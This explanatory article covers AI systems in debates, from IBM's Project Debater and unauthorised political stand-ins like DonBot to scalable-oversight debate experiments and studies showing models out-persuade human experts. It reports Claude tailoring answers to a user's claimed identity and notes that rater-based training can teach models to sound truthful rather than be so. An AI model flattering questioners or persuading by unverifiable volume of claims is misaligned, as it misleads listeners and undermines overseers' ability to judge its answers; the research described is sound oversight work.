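# AI systems as participants in debates, and what their performance shows about machine testimony

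## What it means for a machine to take part in a debate

In a debate, speakers defend opposite sides of a question under set rules, and an audience or a judge decides between them. Since 2018, AI systems have debated people in public and have also joined them on teams. Politicians have debated AI versions of absent rivals, and legislators have questioned AI systems. Researchers also have AI systems debate each other while a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Their aim is to supervise AI systems, which people already use on questions they could not answer themselves. An argument between two systems may help an overseer catch a false answer.

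### The roles

An AI system is a *contestant* when it argues one side alone against a person. IBM built Project Debater to argue on stage, and it took this role in San Francisco in June 2018. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, each side had four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to sum up, and the system listened to the Israeli debate champion Noa Ovadia before replying. In January 2026, the Indian news anchor Arnab Goswami debated Blue Machines AI, a commercial voice system. His own network, Republic, reported the debate in *Arnab Vs AI* (2026).

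In a *mixed team*, people and machines argue on the same side, which makes it harder to tell whose performance won the debate. Project Debater opened for both sides at the Cambridge Union in November 2019. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reported that the system had condensed more than 1,100 arguments from the public, and that two human teams then elaborated on the arguments and gave the rebuttals. Because the system had argued both cases, the audience's vote could not count for or against it. In a debate in Beijing on 18 October 2026, each side had two doctoral students and two AI agents, and people and agents took turns speaking and rebutting each other, according to the Beijing Daily's *AI辩手嘴皮子有多厉害* (2026).

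A *stand-in* speaks in the name of a real person who is absent. In two Virginia campaigns, a rival controlled what the absent politician appeared to say. In 2024 Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress, built a stand-in to represent the incumbent, Don Beyer, in a debate that Beyer did not plan to attend. Bensinger reported for Reuters that Hensel did not have Beyer's permission. A year later John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, staged a debate on YouTube with a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi.

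A *witness* answers questions to inform the questioners, not to win for a side. In October 2022, a House of Lords committee heard from Ai-Da, a robot that speaks through a language model (a system that generates text from patterns in its training data). According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair ruled that the robot was providing evidence but "is not a witness in its own right", and that its creator was responsible for its statements.

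In the remaining role, the only speakers are two AI systems, which argue for different answers to the same question before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and settle it by majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate meant for supervision, in which a judge outside the argument has to decide which answer is correct.

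### Where the words came from

The San Francisco audience saw Project Debater as a black obelisk the height of a person, with three dots that indicated when it was listening or preparing (Fortune, 2018). When US senator Bernie Sanders questioned Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, in March 2026, he faced what looked like a smartphone on a microphone stand (Carvao, 2026). Such machines are remote participants, meaning that their words reach the audience through a loudspeaker, a screen or an operator, and the process behind the words is hidden. With a human speaker, even one reading lines that someone else wrote, the audience can see who is talking and whether that person is listening, and can hold the speaker to the words afterwards. The audience has to ask about these things when the speaker is a remote machine.

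Reid's campaign, not an AI system, compiled the answers that the "AI" opponent gave in his debate. Governing's *A Fake Debate in Virginia Raises Real Questions About AI in Politics* (2025) and Semafor's *Virginia AI debate highlights new political tactics* (2025) both reported that the answers came from Hashmi's interviews, her website and occasionally far-right news sources, while software imitated her voice. A viewer who thought the opponent argued badly was therefore judging the work of Reid's staff. The same loudspeaker can deliver three kinds of statement, which the philosopher Ori Freiman distinguishes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024): statements that an AI system generates, ready-made statements that a device plays back, and a person's message that a device merely passes on.

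A language model's output depends heavily on the text it is given beforehand, so it matters who chose that text. Hensel built DonBot, his stand-in for Beyer, on an OpenAI model and chose to give it Beyer's official websites, his press releases and federal election data. Even a detail about the questioner can change the answer. After the Sanders interview, critics cited by Gizmodo found that Claude conceded massive data collection to a user who claimed to be Sanders and played it down for one who claimed to be Donald Trump. An audience that hears only the first answer cannot notice the difference.

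The same model can give a different answer each time, so an operator can generate twenty and broadcast the best. That answer shows what the system can do on a good attempt, but not what it usually does. Ai-Da's creator asked the Lords for their questions in advance, explaining that the responses are better when the language model has longer to work. That may well be true, but the extra time also allows a person to choose among the answers. Choosing the topic has a similar effect, and IBM took the topics of its first demonstrations from a curated list.

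One test of whether a system took part in a debate is whether it received its opponent's words before it replied. Government Technology reported that when Project Debater faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in 2019, it had no internet connection and argued from its stored knowledge and the arguments he made. A script prepared beforehand cannot respond to an opponent's arguments. Reid could rebut the Hashmi voice with no risk that it would rebut him, so the event looked like a debate but was in substance two separate speeches.

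Answering these questions honestly will often mean naming several people. Freiman uses an existing term, the problem of "many hands", for cases where engineers, companies and operators all contribute to a statement and it may be unclear who has to answer for it if it is false. The Lords' chair dealt with this problem by naming one person.

### How a debate gets a winner

The Democratic Party of Virginia called Reid's debate fake, then congratulated the AI-generated Hashmi on winning it. Organisers who want a more serious result commonly use one of two methods.

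Many public debates pick a winner by *vote shift*. The audience votes for, against or undecided before the debate and votes again after it. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) defines each side's "delta" as its percentage of the vote after the debate minus its percentage before, and the side with the larger delta wins. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour won because it gained 20 points and the side against gained 5. A side can win while most of the room still disagrees with it. If support for a motion rises from 10% to 35% and opposition rises from 60% to 65%, the side in favour wins by 25 points to 5.

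The method has known defects. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had just won such a vote, complained in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, on his blog Bet On It, that whoever defends a position with no initial support cannot lose. Conversely, a side that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Gene Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum debates, counts only people who vote both times, but he concedes in his *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that voters can game the system. A supporter can do this by voting against her own side first and for it afterwards.

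Better counting could fix some of these problems, but the vote shift would still measure how far the speakers moved the audience, not whether the motion is true. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) modelled 118 debates of this type using both the content of the arguments and the style of the language, and predicted the winning side 73.7% of the time. Content mattered in that model, so the vote reflects more than delivery, but persuasive content can still be wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that the machines' advantage over skilled human persuaders came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. This can persuade listeners who have no time to check whether the information is right. Other audience polls have the same limit. In IBM's 2018 snap poll, a majority said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge more than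 its opponent had, which shows only what they believed they had learned.

The second method is a judge's *verdict on a question with a known answer*. The experimenters pick a question that they can already answer, assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, and keep the judge in the dark. Then they count how often the judge ends up right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Their judges stated a probability for each answer, and the score was

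$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who puts 90% on the correct answer after continuing twice scores about −0.25. One who puts 10% on it scores about −3.42. Over many debates a judge does best by reporting what she really believes and by stopping once another round would teach her little.

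Each debater's target in that experiment was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the debater's own answer, whether or not that answer was right. The debaters therefore worked to persuade, while the experimenters measured truth. The hope behind debate as supervision is that trying to persuade a judge, against a competent opponent, will lead to true answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people for their opinion before and after a debate, as a vote-shift study does, but scored both opinions against the facts. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A vote shift on the same debates would have shown that people changed their minds, but not whether their new opinions were more accurate.

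Experimenters can score a verdict only if somebody knows the answer. Nobody can score a verdict on whether the state should subsidise space exploration, because the answer depends partly on what people value. But supervisors most want help with questions whose answers nobody knows. Experimenters therefore have to simulate this ignorance, for instance by hiding a text from the judge, and then argue that the result applies to questions nobody can answer.

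### Scalable oversight and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check. Debate is one of several proposed methods. Carro and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems more intelligent than humans, while Michael and colleagues require only that the systems "know things we don't". The second definition is more useful for interpreting experiments because it covers any gap in knowledge, including the gap between a person who has read a story and one who has not.

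Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy* as a comparison to test whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time and let the consultant's speeches run twice as long, so that the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs shape its later behaviour. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful.

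Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to accept the reply is in the judge's position. However, unlike an everyday chatbot, the consultant in these experiments is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so the judges' accuracy can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users go wrong.

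### Taking a word and checking an argument

*Testimony* is a statement offered for the hearer to believe on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about distant places or past events comes this way. Freiman describes a common view among philosophers that a person who tells somebody something takes on responsibility for its truth. Partly for that reason, many of them deny that a machine can testify. People still believe machines, and Freiman gives the example of a driver who hears the navigation system announce that a road is closed and believes it.

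Listeners can also check a speaker's argument instead of taking the speaker's word. Suppose an AI debater argues for lowering the speed limit in a town debate. It tells the audience that a study of forty towns found that road deaths fell by a quarter after such a change, and concludes that this town should expect the same.

A listener who takes the machine's word believes in the study and its result because the machine reported them. She needs no knowledge of traffic research, but she does need grounds for thinking that the machine reports studies accurately, and these depend on where its words came from. Language models sometimes cite studies that do not exist. However fluent the speech, her grounds are poor if a campaign for lower speed limits wrote the machine's instructions, or if an operator discarded drafts that mentioned less favourable studies.

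A listener who instead checks the argument has to find the study, confirm that it reports a quarter fewer deaths, and then decide whether the conclusion follows. It might not follow if the forty towns also put up speed cameras that year, or if they had far more accidents to begin with than his own town has. Who wrote the argument hardly matters for this last step, since a sound inference is still sound if a campaign drafted it. But checking takes time and skill, and he cannot do it at all if the subject is hard enough.

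An opponent makes it easier for a listener to judge an argument. Suppose one debater cites a study of towns, and the other replies that the study is real but most of the towns had installed cameras. The listener can now focus on settling that point instead of searching the whole argument for a flaw. But he still relies on testimony, because unless he checks for the cameras himself, he is taking the opponent's word for them.

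Michael and colleagues designed their experiment so that the judge did not have to rely entirely on the debaters' word. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story, and the software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The rest of the speech was the debater's own account of what the quotations meant and why they mattered. Even an exact quotation can mislead if the next sentence in the story reverses its meaning, and only the opponent, who has the whole story, can show the judge that sentence.

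## Public debates with a machine speaker, 2018 to 2026

Public debates with machines are best read as individual cases, since one debate can't show how often the same thing would happen again. Some are also much better documented than others. IBM published the design of Project Debater and tested it on dozens of topics, whereas the record of later events is mostly news reports, some of them from the organisers themselves.

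### How Project Debater built a speech

Noam Slonim, who led the project from IBM's laboratory in Haifa, had the idea in 2011, the year IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* (Carville and Kahn, *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, 2019). His team started work the following year. They thought it implausible that one model could handle the whole task, so they split it among separate components, which Slonim, Bilu and colleagues described in *An autonomous debating system* (Nature, 2021). Today a single language model can write a debate speech from a one-line instruction.

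The first component searched for arguments. Before any debate, the software had split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed each sentence by its words, the names in it and the Wikipedia topics it touched on. When the system received a motion, it searched this index for claims and evidence. The team defined a claim as a concise statement that clearly takes a side on the motion, and evidence as a single sentence that gives some indication of whether a claim is true and does not merely state a belief. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, and other software determined which side each one supported.

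The machine could also search for related topics that the motion didn't mention. In a debate about the two-party system in the United States, it might look for arguments about multi-party systems. It would then have to recognise that praise for a multi-party system counts against the two-party one. Mistakes about which side an argument supports were among its most common errors, and such mistakes help the opponent.

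People supplied the second source of material, a library of general arguments that apply to many motions. In *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim told Amer that opponents of a ban on alcohol or the organ trade can warn of a black market. The same warning would be absurd in a debate about banning internet cookies, so the system needed a classifier to judge which arguments fitted the motion. The library also held counter-arguments, quotations and analogies.

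Project Debater prepared rebuttals in advance by listing claims the other side might make, with possible replies. IBM's speech recognition software transcribed the opponent's speech, and other components checked which of the listed claims the opponent had made. The system then used the matching replies. It also had ready-made responses to a few charged words, such as "harmful". If the opponent made a point that was not on the list, the system could at best reply to something else.

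The last component removed repetitive arguments and grouped the rest by meaning. It found a theme for each group, such as poverty, chose which arguments to keep, and fitted them into a template one paragraph at a time. A synthetic voice read out the result. At live events, IBM told the audience that the greeting was scripted.

Slonim and colleagues measured what the speeches on 78 motions consisted of. Sentences from the newspaper search made up 41.8% of the words, the library 27.0%, stock phrases 17.6% and rebuttal most of the rest. People had written or edited nearly 45% of the words in advance (the library and stock phrases), and the newspaper sentences had human authors too. IBM called the system's reasoning "unscripted", which is fair in the sense that nobody wrote the speech as a whole, but the machine mainly selected and arranged sentences that people had written. A listener who believed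 one of its statistics was relying on a journalist's accuracy as well as on the software.

### San Francisco, June 2018

On 18 June 2018, IBM staged two short debates at its San Francisco offices. Project Debater argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, then for greater use of telemedicine against another Israeli debater, Dan Zafrir. The computer was elsewhere and had no internet access, according to Cutter Consortium's *Making Good Points* (2018).

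IBM was involved in almost every part of the event. Kelleher reported in *IBM's Jeopardy-Winning AI Is Now Ready to Debate You* (2018) that both opponents had already been working with the project. Most of the guests were journalists, about 50 of them, but The Irish Times noted that many IBM employees also attended and may have been rooting for the machine. Chris Reed, the only academic IBM had invited, wrote in *IBM's debating computer* (2018) that the topics came from a list of 40. He believed that they were chosen at random and that the system had not trained on them, although a random draw would still exclude any topic rejected when the list was compiled.

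Reed was impressed that the system could produce a largely grammatical and more or less coherent four-minute speech at all. But as it went on, he noticed it jumping between topics, and the rebuttal sounded increasingly repetitive to him. The Irish Times also reported that the machine made the same economic point several times in slightly different words. In the middle of a sentence about an astronaut, it said "voiceover", apparently because it had taken the passage from a video transcript. It also claimed that space exploration mattered more than good roads, improved schools or better healthcare, which few human advocates of a space programme would dare to say.

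Observers disagreed about how well the system responded to its opponents. Reed wrote that it ignored them, while Kelleher found that it answered their points directly and once accused an opponent, apparently with some justification, of getting his facts wrong. Both impressions are compatible with how it worked. It could reply to a point it recognised, but it had no plan for the exchange as a whole.

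Sources also disagree about the result. Cutter Consortium reported that Ovadia won the first debate and Project Debater won the second, and The Irish Times reported that the audience found the machine more persuasive than Zafrir. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely* reported that at least nine people moved to the machine's side on telemedicine. But a 2021 press summary on Nature Asia described the system as "yet to win a debate". The summary may have counted only the 2019 debate, which Slonim's team treated as the official debut. Nine people changing their minds, in a small audience that included the company's own staff, is weak evidence of persuasive skill.

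### The debate with Harish Natarajan

IBM held a larger debate on 11 February 2019, during its Think conference in San Francisco. The opponent, Harish Natarajan, had been a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships and European champion in 2012. Estimates of the audience range from about 700, in Government Technology, to about 800, in Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Both sides learned the motion, "we should subsidise preschools", 15 minutes before they spoke. According to Slonim and colleagues, the motion had never been in the system's training data.

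Project Debater argued for subsidising preschool. It cited research and quoted politicians, claiming that preschool helps poor children, improves results at school and reduces crime, and it presented the subsidy as a moral duty. Natarajan replied that such subsidies often end up as politically motivated gifts to the middle class and that governments could spend the money better elsewhere. His argument did not require him to deny any of the research.

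The system answered some of Natarajan's points but largely failed to address his repeated argument that governments have limited budgets, as TechTarget reported. Any experienced debater would expect that argument in a debate about a subsidy. The audience could not tell whether the system had failed to list the argument beforehand, had failed to recognise it in Natarajan's words, or had found no good reply.

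The audience voted before and after the debate. Slonim and colleagues report the first vote, and Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), in the student newspaper of Imperial College London, reports the second. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Position on the motion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
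| Neither | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won because his side gained 17 points while the machine's side lost 17. VentureBeat (2019) reported a draw on changing minds, apparently because it counted the same movement twice, once as people leaving one side and once as people joining the other. Most of the audience still supported Project Debater's side after the debate.

The starting positions favoured Natarajan because, as Slonim and colleagues point out, he had 87% of the audience left to win over and the machine had 21%. If the two speakers had been equally persuasive, and each had won over a quarter of the people who did not start on that speaker's side, Natarajan's side would have gained 21.75 percentage points and lost 3.25, rising from 13% to 31.5%. Support for the motion would have fallen from 79% to 64.5%. These figures are close to the real ones, so the vote is compatible with two equally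 persuasive speakers.

The vote totals don't show how many people moved in each direction, so Natarajan and the machine may not have been equally persuasive. But the vote is poor evidence that Natarajan argued much better, and someone who wanted to show that would have to repeat the debate with the sides exchanged.

The audience also said which speaker had better enriched their knowledge. Project Debater got 58%, according to Felix, and Natarajan got 20%, according to Synced (2019). Government Technology reported the opposite result, probably by mistake, since several other accounts put the machine ahead. Slonim told Amer that the system had scored significantly higher than people on this question in almost all of its debates.

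The two answers are compatible. Someone can learn from the machine that preschool improves results at school, and still conclude from Natarajan's argument that a general subsidy is a bad way to provide it. He disputed that the facts justified the policy. Listeners could follow that argument without knowing anything about education research, but it was harder for them to judge the machine's facts during the debate.

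Slonim suggested to Amer that people accepted those facts because they knew the speaker was a machine and therefore considered its numbers reliable. If he is right, the high score for "knowledge" partly measures the audience's trust in machines. That trust would have helped the system just as much if a figure had been wrong.

### The tests behind the show

Slonim and colleagues acknowledged that a single audience vote was a poor measure, and ran tests on 78 motions. In one test, they collected up to nine opening speeches on each motion from Project Debater, human experts and simpler methods such as OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Fifteen paid annotators, who did not know the origin of the speeches, rated each one from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the motion. Project Debater scored significantly higher than all the other automatic methods and significantly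 lower than the human experts, though fairly close to them.

In a second test, closer to a full debate, twenty annotators per motion read an opening speech by Project Debater, a human expert's speech against the motion, and the machine's reply. They then rated whether the first speaker was giving a "decent performance". The average score was above the neutral 3 on 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 on 50. As a check, the team sometimes replaced the reply with one the system had written for a different motion. The scores fell, so the annotators paid attention to the content.

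Neither test measures success against a live opponent. The human speech in the second test was written as an answer to another person's opening, so the expert had no chance to rebut the machine. A decent performance is also a modest standard, and the annotators did not have to check whether the evidence was true.

The system's failures are a better guide to its usual level than its average scores. On a separate set of 36 motions, IBM's in-house annotators scored 11 below neutral. Some of those speeches went wrong throughout. On a motion to increase artificial insemination, the system brought in arguments about livestock. On whether to stop subsidising athletes, it dwelt on the harm sport does to athletes' health and only partly addressed the subsidy. The system's speeches on a motion were also shorter in the low-scoring group, averaging 793 words compared with 1,496 in the best group, mainly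 because the newspaper search had found less to use.

An organiser who chose a widely discussed topic, such as preschool, would have had a good chance of seeing the system at its best. This doesn't mean that IBM rigged the 2019 motion, but one successful debate is weak evidence of how the system would have handled a topic that newspapers rarely discuss.

### The same machine on both sides

At the Cambridge Union on 21 November 2019, IBM presented a different use of the technology, which it called Speech by Crowd and hoped to sell to businesses. The motion was that AI will bring more harm than good. In the week before the debate, members of the public had submitted arguments through a website. Kahn reported that the software classed 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded others as irrelevant. It reduced each side's arguments to five themes and added a few sentences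 of supporting evidence to each theme.

There was little contest in the part of the evening given to IBM's machine, because human teams gave the rebuttals. Each team had two members, according to Mitchell (2021), a scholar of debate. *In a first, IBM's computer debater faces off against itself* (2019), an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, nevertheless presented the evening as a contest between the machine and itself.

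The software filtered out obscenities and racist remarks that some people had submitted, perhaps hoping to hear the machine repeat them on stage. But it also presented an argument about bias as a point in AI's favour, as Slonim admitted to Kahn, and it repeated itself once or twice. Misplacing an argument matters more here than in an ordinary debate, where it embarrasses the debater. When software is meant to summarise what a thousand people think, the mistake attributes to some of them an opinion they don't hold, and an audience that never sees the submissions can't detect the error.

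IBM had trained the software that selected the arguments on more than 30,000 arguments that human reviewers had rated for persuasiveness. A summary built on such ratings will tend to favour persuasive arguments, which may not be the most accurate or the most common. The 570 and 511 submissions came from people who chose to visit the website, so they did not measure public opinion. At the end, 52.1% of the audience of 300 voted against the motion.

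In December 2021 the Oxford Union heard Megatron, a language model from the chip company Nvidia, argue both for and against the motion that AI will never be ethical. Unlike Project Debater, which had mostly put together existing sentences, Megatron composed new ones from patterns in its training text, so a listener could not trace a statement back to a particular newspaper article. Both speeches were fluent, but neither was evidence of what the model "thought". Human debaters also argue for positions they reject. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, spoke for the motion in the Cambridge debate while believing that AI can do "tremendous good". But the audience could ask Lawrence for his real opinion afterwards. Whether a language model has a real opinion to give is a question about sincerity for the philosophy of testimony.

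### A candidate's copy and a television studio

DonBot, the stand-in for Congressman Don Beyer in a Virginia debate in October 2024, had a narrower task than these systems: to answer as one particular man would. Bentley Hensel's choice of sources gave it a reasonable basis for stating positions Beyer had already published. But debates raise questions that no press release covers, and the model had to make up plausible answers to those. Viewers could not tell which answers came from Beyer's record and which were invented. Beyer had never agreed to the arrangement and had not approved any of the answers.

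DonBot also lost its access to OpenAI's model. Unlike a candidate who debates in person, Hensel's stand-in depended on a company that could withdraw its service. This dependence gives the company some power to limit misuse, but withdrawing service does little for an audience that has already heard the answers, and a developer may be able to switch to another model.

The debate between Arnab Goswami and Blue Machines AI in January 2026 lasted an hour, much longer than Project Debater's debate with Natarajan, which took about 25 minutes. A longer debate gives a system more chances to contradict itself or lose track of the argument, so a fluent performance over an hour would be more impressive. But Goswami's network and the system's vendor both gained from a lively programme, so viewers should treat their claims about the system's abilities as advertising until someone independent has tested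 it.

### Robots and mixed teams in Beijing

In the autumn of 2025, fourteen teams from universities, schools and companies entered a robot debating competition in Beijing. In the opening rounds, each team had to field one person and one robot (China Daily, 2025). In the semifinals, the robots debated people from other teams, and the judges scored the robots on five qualities, including logical reasoning and language proficiency, regardless of who won (Yang, *First robotics debate competition holds semifinals in Beijing*, 2025). Such scores avoid the problem that starting positions cause for vote shifts, but they depend on the judges' idea of good reasoning and good language. In the final, a robot from the company Noetix beat one from Hubei University in a debate on whether robots will one day dominate humanity (Yang, *Local team wins Beijing's first robotics debate competition*, 2025).

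The debate of 18 October 2026, a side event at a conference on AI and protein science, was about whether people still need to learn programming in the age of AI. On each team, doctoral students spoke first and third and AI agents spoke second and fourth, according to Beijing Daily's *北京怀柔科学城上演特殊辩论赛 4名博士生带“AI队友”打辩论* (2026). The students and agents therefore had to continue each other's arguments.

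In one representative exchange, the side in favour of programming asked how people who cannot program would recognise logical errors in an AI system's output. An agent on the other side replied that someone given the wrong route by an AI system can check it against another map without knowing how to program. The reply addresses the question, and the example is easy to follow. But a good opponent would have pointed out that it avoids the hard cases, because a second map is a ready-made check and most software errors have nothing like it.

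Some spectators wondered whether the agents were reciting prepared lines. Bu Dongbo, a co-chair of the conference, told the Beijing Daily that the agents composed their speeches entirely on the spot, based on what earlier speakers had said. The map reply fits his account, although the agents' developers could easily have foreseen a question about errors. Bu may well be right, but he is not an independent source, because he works at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where a team built all four agents and the software platform for the debate.

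Sun Yunhai, a physics student whom the organisers named best debater, said he could agree tactics beforehand with a human partner, but found it hard to predict an AI partner's next sentence and had to adapt to whatever it said. He thought the agents had improved in language and logic but that people were still better at planning a debate. This is one debater's opinion after one event, though Reed had made a similar complaint in 2018 about a very different system, which he said had only a rudimentary notion of how an argument fits together.

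The judges preferred the side against learning programming and the audience preferred the side in favour, so the organisers declared a draw. Because each team had two agents, no result could have shown that machines argue better than people. The split does show how much a verdict on the same speeches depends on who gives it.

### How far the events can serve as evidence

An audience can hear whether a machine speaks fluently. Fluent machine speech was news in 2018 because few people had heard a computer talk coherently for four minutes. By 2026 it is routine, and listeners learn little from hearing it again.

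Judging whether a machine responds to its opponent takes more care, because a prepared answer can sound spontaneous when both speakers know the topic in advance. The best evidence is a good reply to a point nobody could have foreseen, such as a remark about something that happened earlier in the same debate. An opponent who wants to test the machine should therefore make some unusual arguments, even if they make winning the vote less likely.

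The table shows what is known about where the words in each main event came from. "Unclear" means that no independent account establishes this.

| Event | What produced the words | Who chose the source material | Who could select the topic or the output | Did the system get its opponent's words before replying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Debater, 2018 | Software that selected and joined sentences written by people | IBM | IBM drew up the list of topics and scripted the greeting | Yes, through speech recognition |
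| Project Debater, 2019 | The same software | IBM | IBM scripted the greeting; the motion was new to the system | Yes, through speech recognition |
| Cambridge Union, 2019 | Software that summarised public submissions | Members of the public, with IBM's software as filter | IBM's software chose the themes | No, it only gave opening speeches |
| Oxford Union, 2021 | Nvidia's Megatron model | Nvidia, through the training text | Unclear | Unclear |
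| DonBot, 2024 | A language model | Hensel, a rival candidate | Hensel controlled the system | Unclear |
| Republic TV, 2026 | Blue Machines' voice system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beijing, 2026 | Four agents from one institute | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, according to the organiser |

The most detailed answers come from IBM, which had an interest in presenting its system well. This is less of a problem because Slonim and colleagues published full transcripts of the 2018 and 2019 debates, with notes on what the system was doing at each stage, so sceptics can look up the claims themselves. For most of the later events, they have only a recording or a news report.

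These events hardly measure accuracy, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to take a machine's word. Listeners in 2018 noticed the word "voiceover" because it made no sense in context, but a wrong crime statistic in a well-formed sentence would have drawn no reaction.

A single public debate cannot show how a system usually performs. Slonim's team needed 78 motions to get a rough idea, and those tests had no live opponents. Experiments that randomly assign many people to human or AI debaters can estimate the average difference in persuasiveness, which staged events cannot.

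Organisers could make their events more informative with little extra effort. Someone with no connection to the developer could choose the motion on the day, and the developer could publish everything the system generated, including what the audience never heard. Organisers could also hold the debate twice, before different audiences, and have the machine switch sides. If IBM had done this in 2019, the audience's strong initial support for preschool subsidies would have worked against the machine in one debate and for it in the other.

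## Experiments on whether machines out-argue people

To compare machines with human persuaders, researchers recruit many people online, ask their opinion on an issue, randomly assign each person to talk to a machine or a human, and then ask their opinion again. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so a difference between their final opinions comes from the partner. It also keeps the audience's starting position from favouring either side, a problem that made the 2019 vote on Project Debater and Harish Natarajan hard to interpret.

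### GPT-4 with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States each had a short, live online debate on a social or political issue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In two of the four conditions, the opponent also received basic personal information about the participant and could use it to tailor arguments.

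The study is best known for one figure: GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary for the press, put it in roughly those words. But the percentage covers only comparisons in which one of the two was more persuasive than the other, so ties drop out. It also restates another result. The odds of higher agreement with the opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a ratio of 1.812 to 1. Odds convert to a probability like this:

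$$p = \frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 0.644$$

Two equally persuasive opponents would each score 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 72% after the same conversion, so GPT-4 had a real advantage over ordinary people, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. The 64% figure is not the share of participants who changed their minds, and it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

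About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as a machine, so its success can't have depended mainly on passing for a person.

Whether the personal information helped is less clear than early reports suggested. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, found that GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans when it lacked the information. Showing that the information made the difference requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it. The published article reported that this comparison was significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew the result in their *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours personal information, with 48.7% higher odds, but the interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

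A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from personalization. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data, including giving the model the participant's explanation of her views. On average, personal data increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Personalization may matter more in other settings. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to traits such as personality, and found them effective in marketing and health as well as politics.

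### Experts against the machine

Salvi's human debaters were ordinary people arguing about topics they had not chosen, so beating them is a modest achievement. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who might do better and gave them time and money to prepare.

Researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model trying to raise that rating. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured persuasion as the additional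 shift in ratings compared with that group.

The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. All had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. They shifted opinion by about 13 points. The table shows how the human groups compared.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
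|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Representative UK sample, no preparation | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition; three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
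| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with some 10,000 conversations behind them; a week's notice | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted to use the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. In every group except the first, the best performers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

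In the first two experiments, the best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9. The AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the position and 3.7 among those who already agreed more. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

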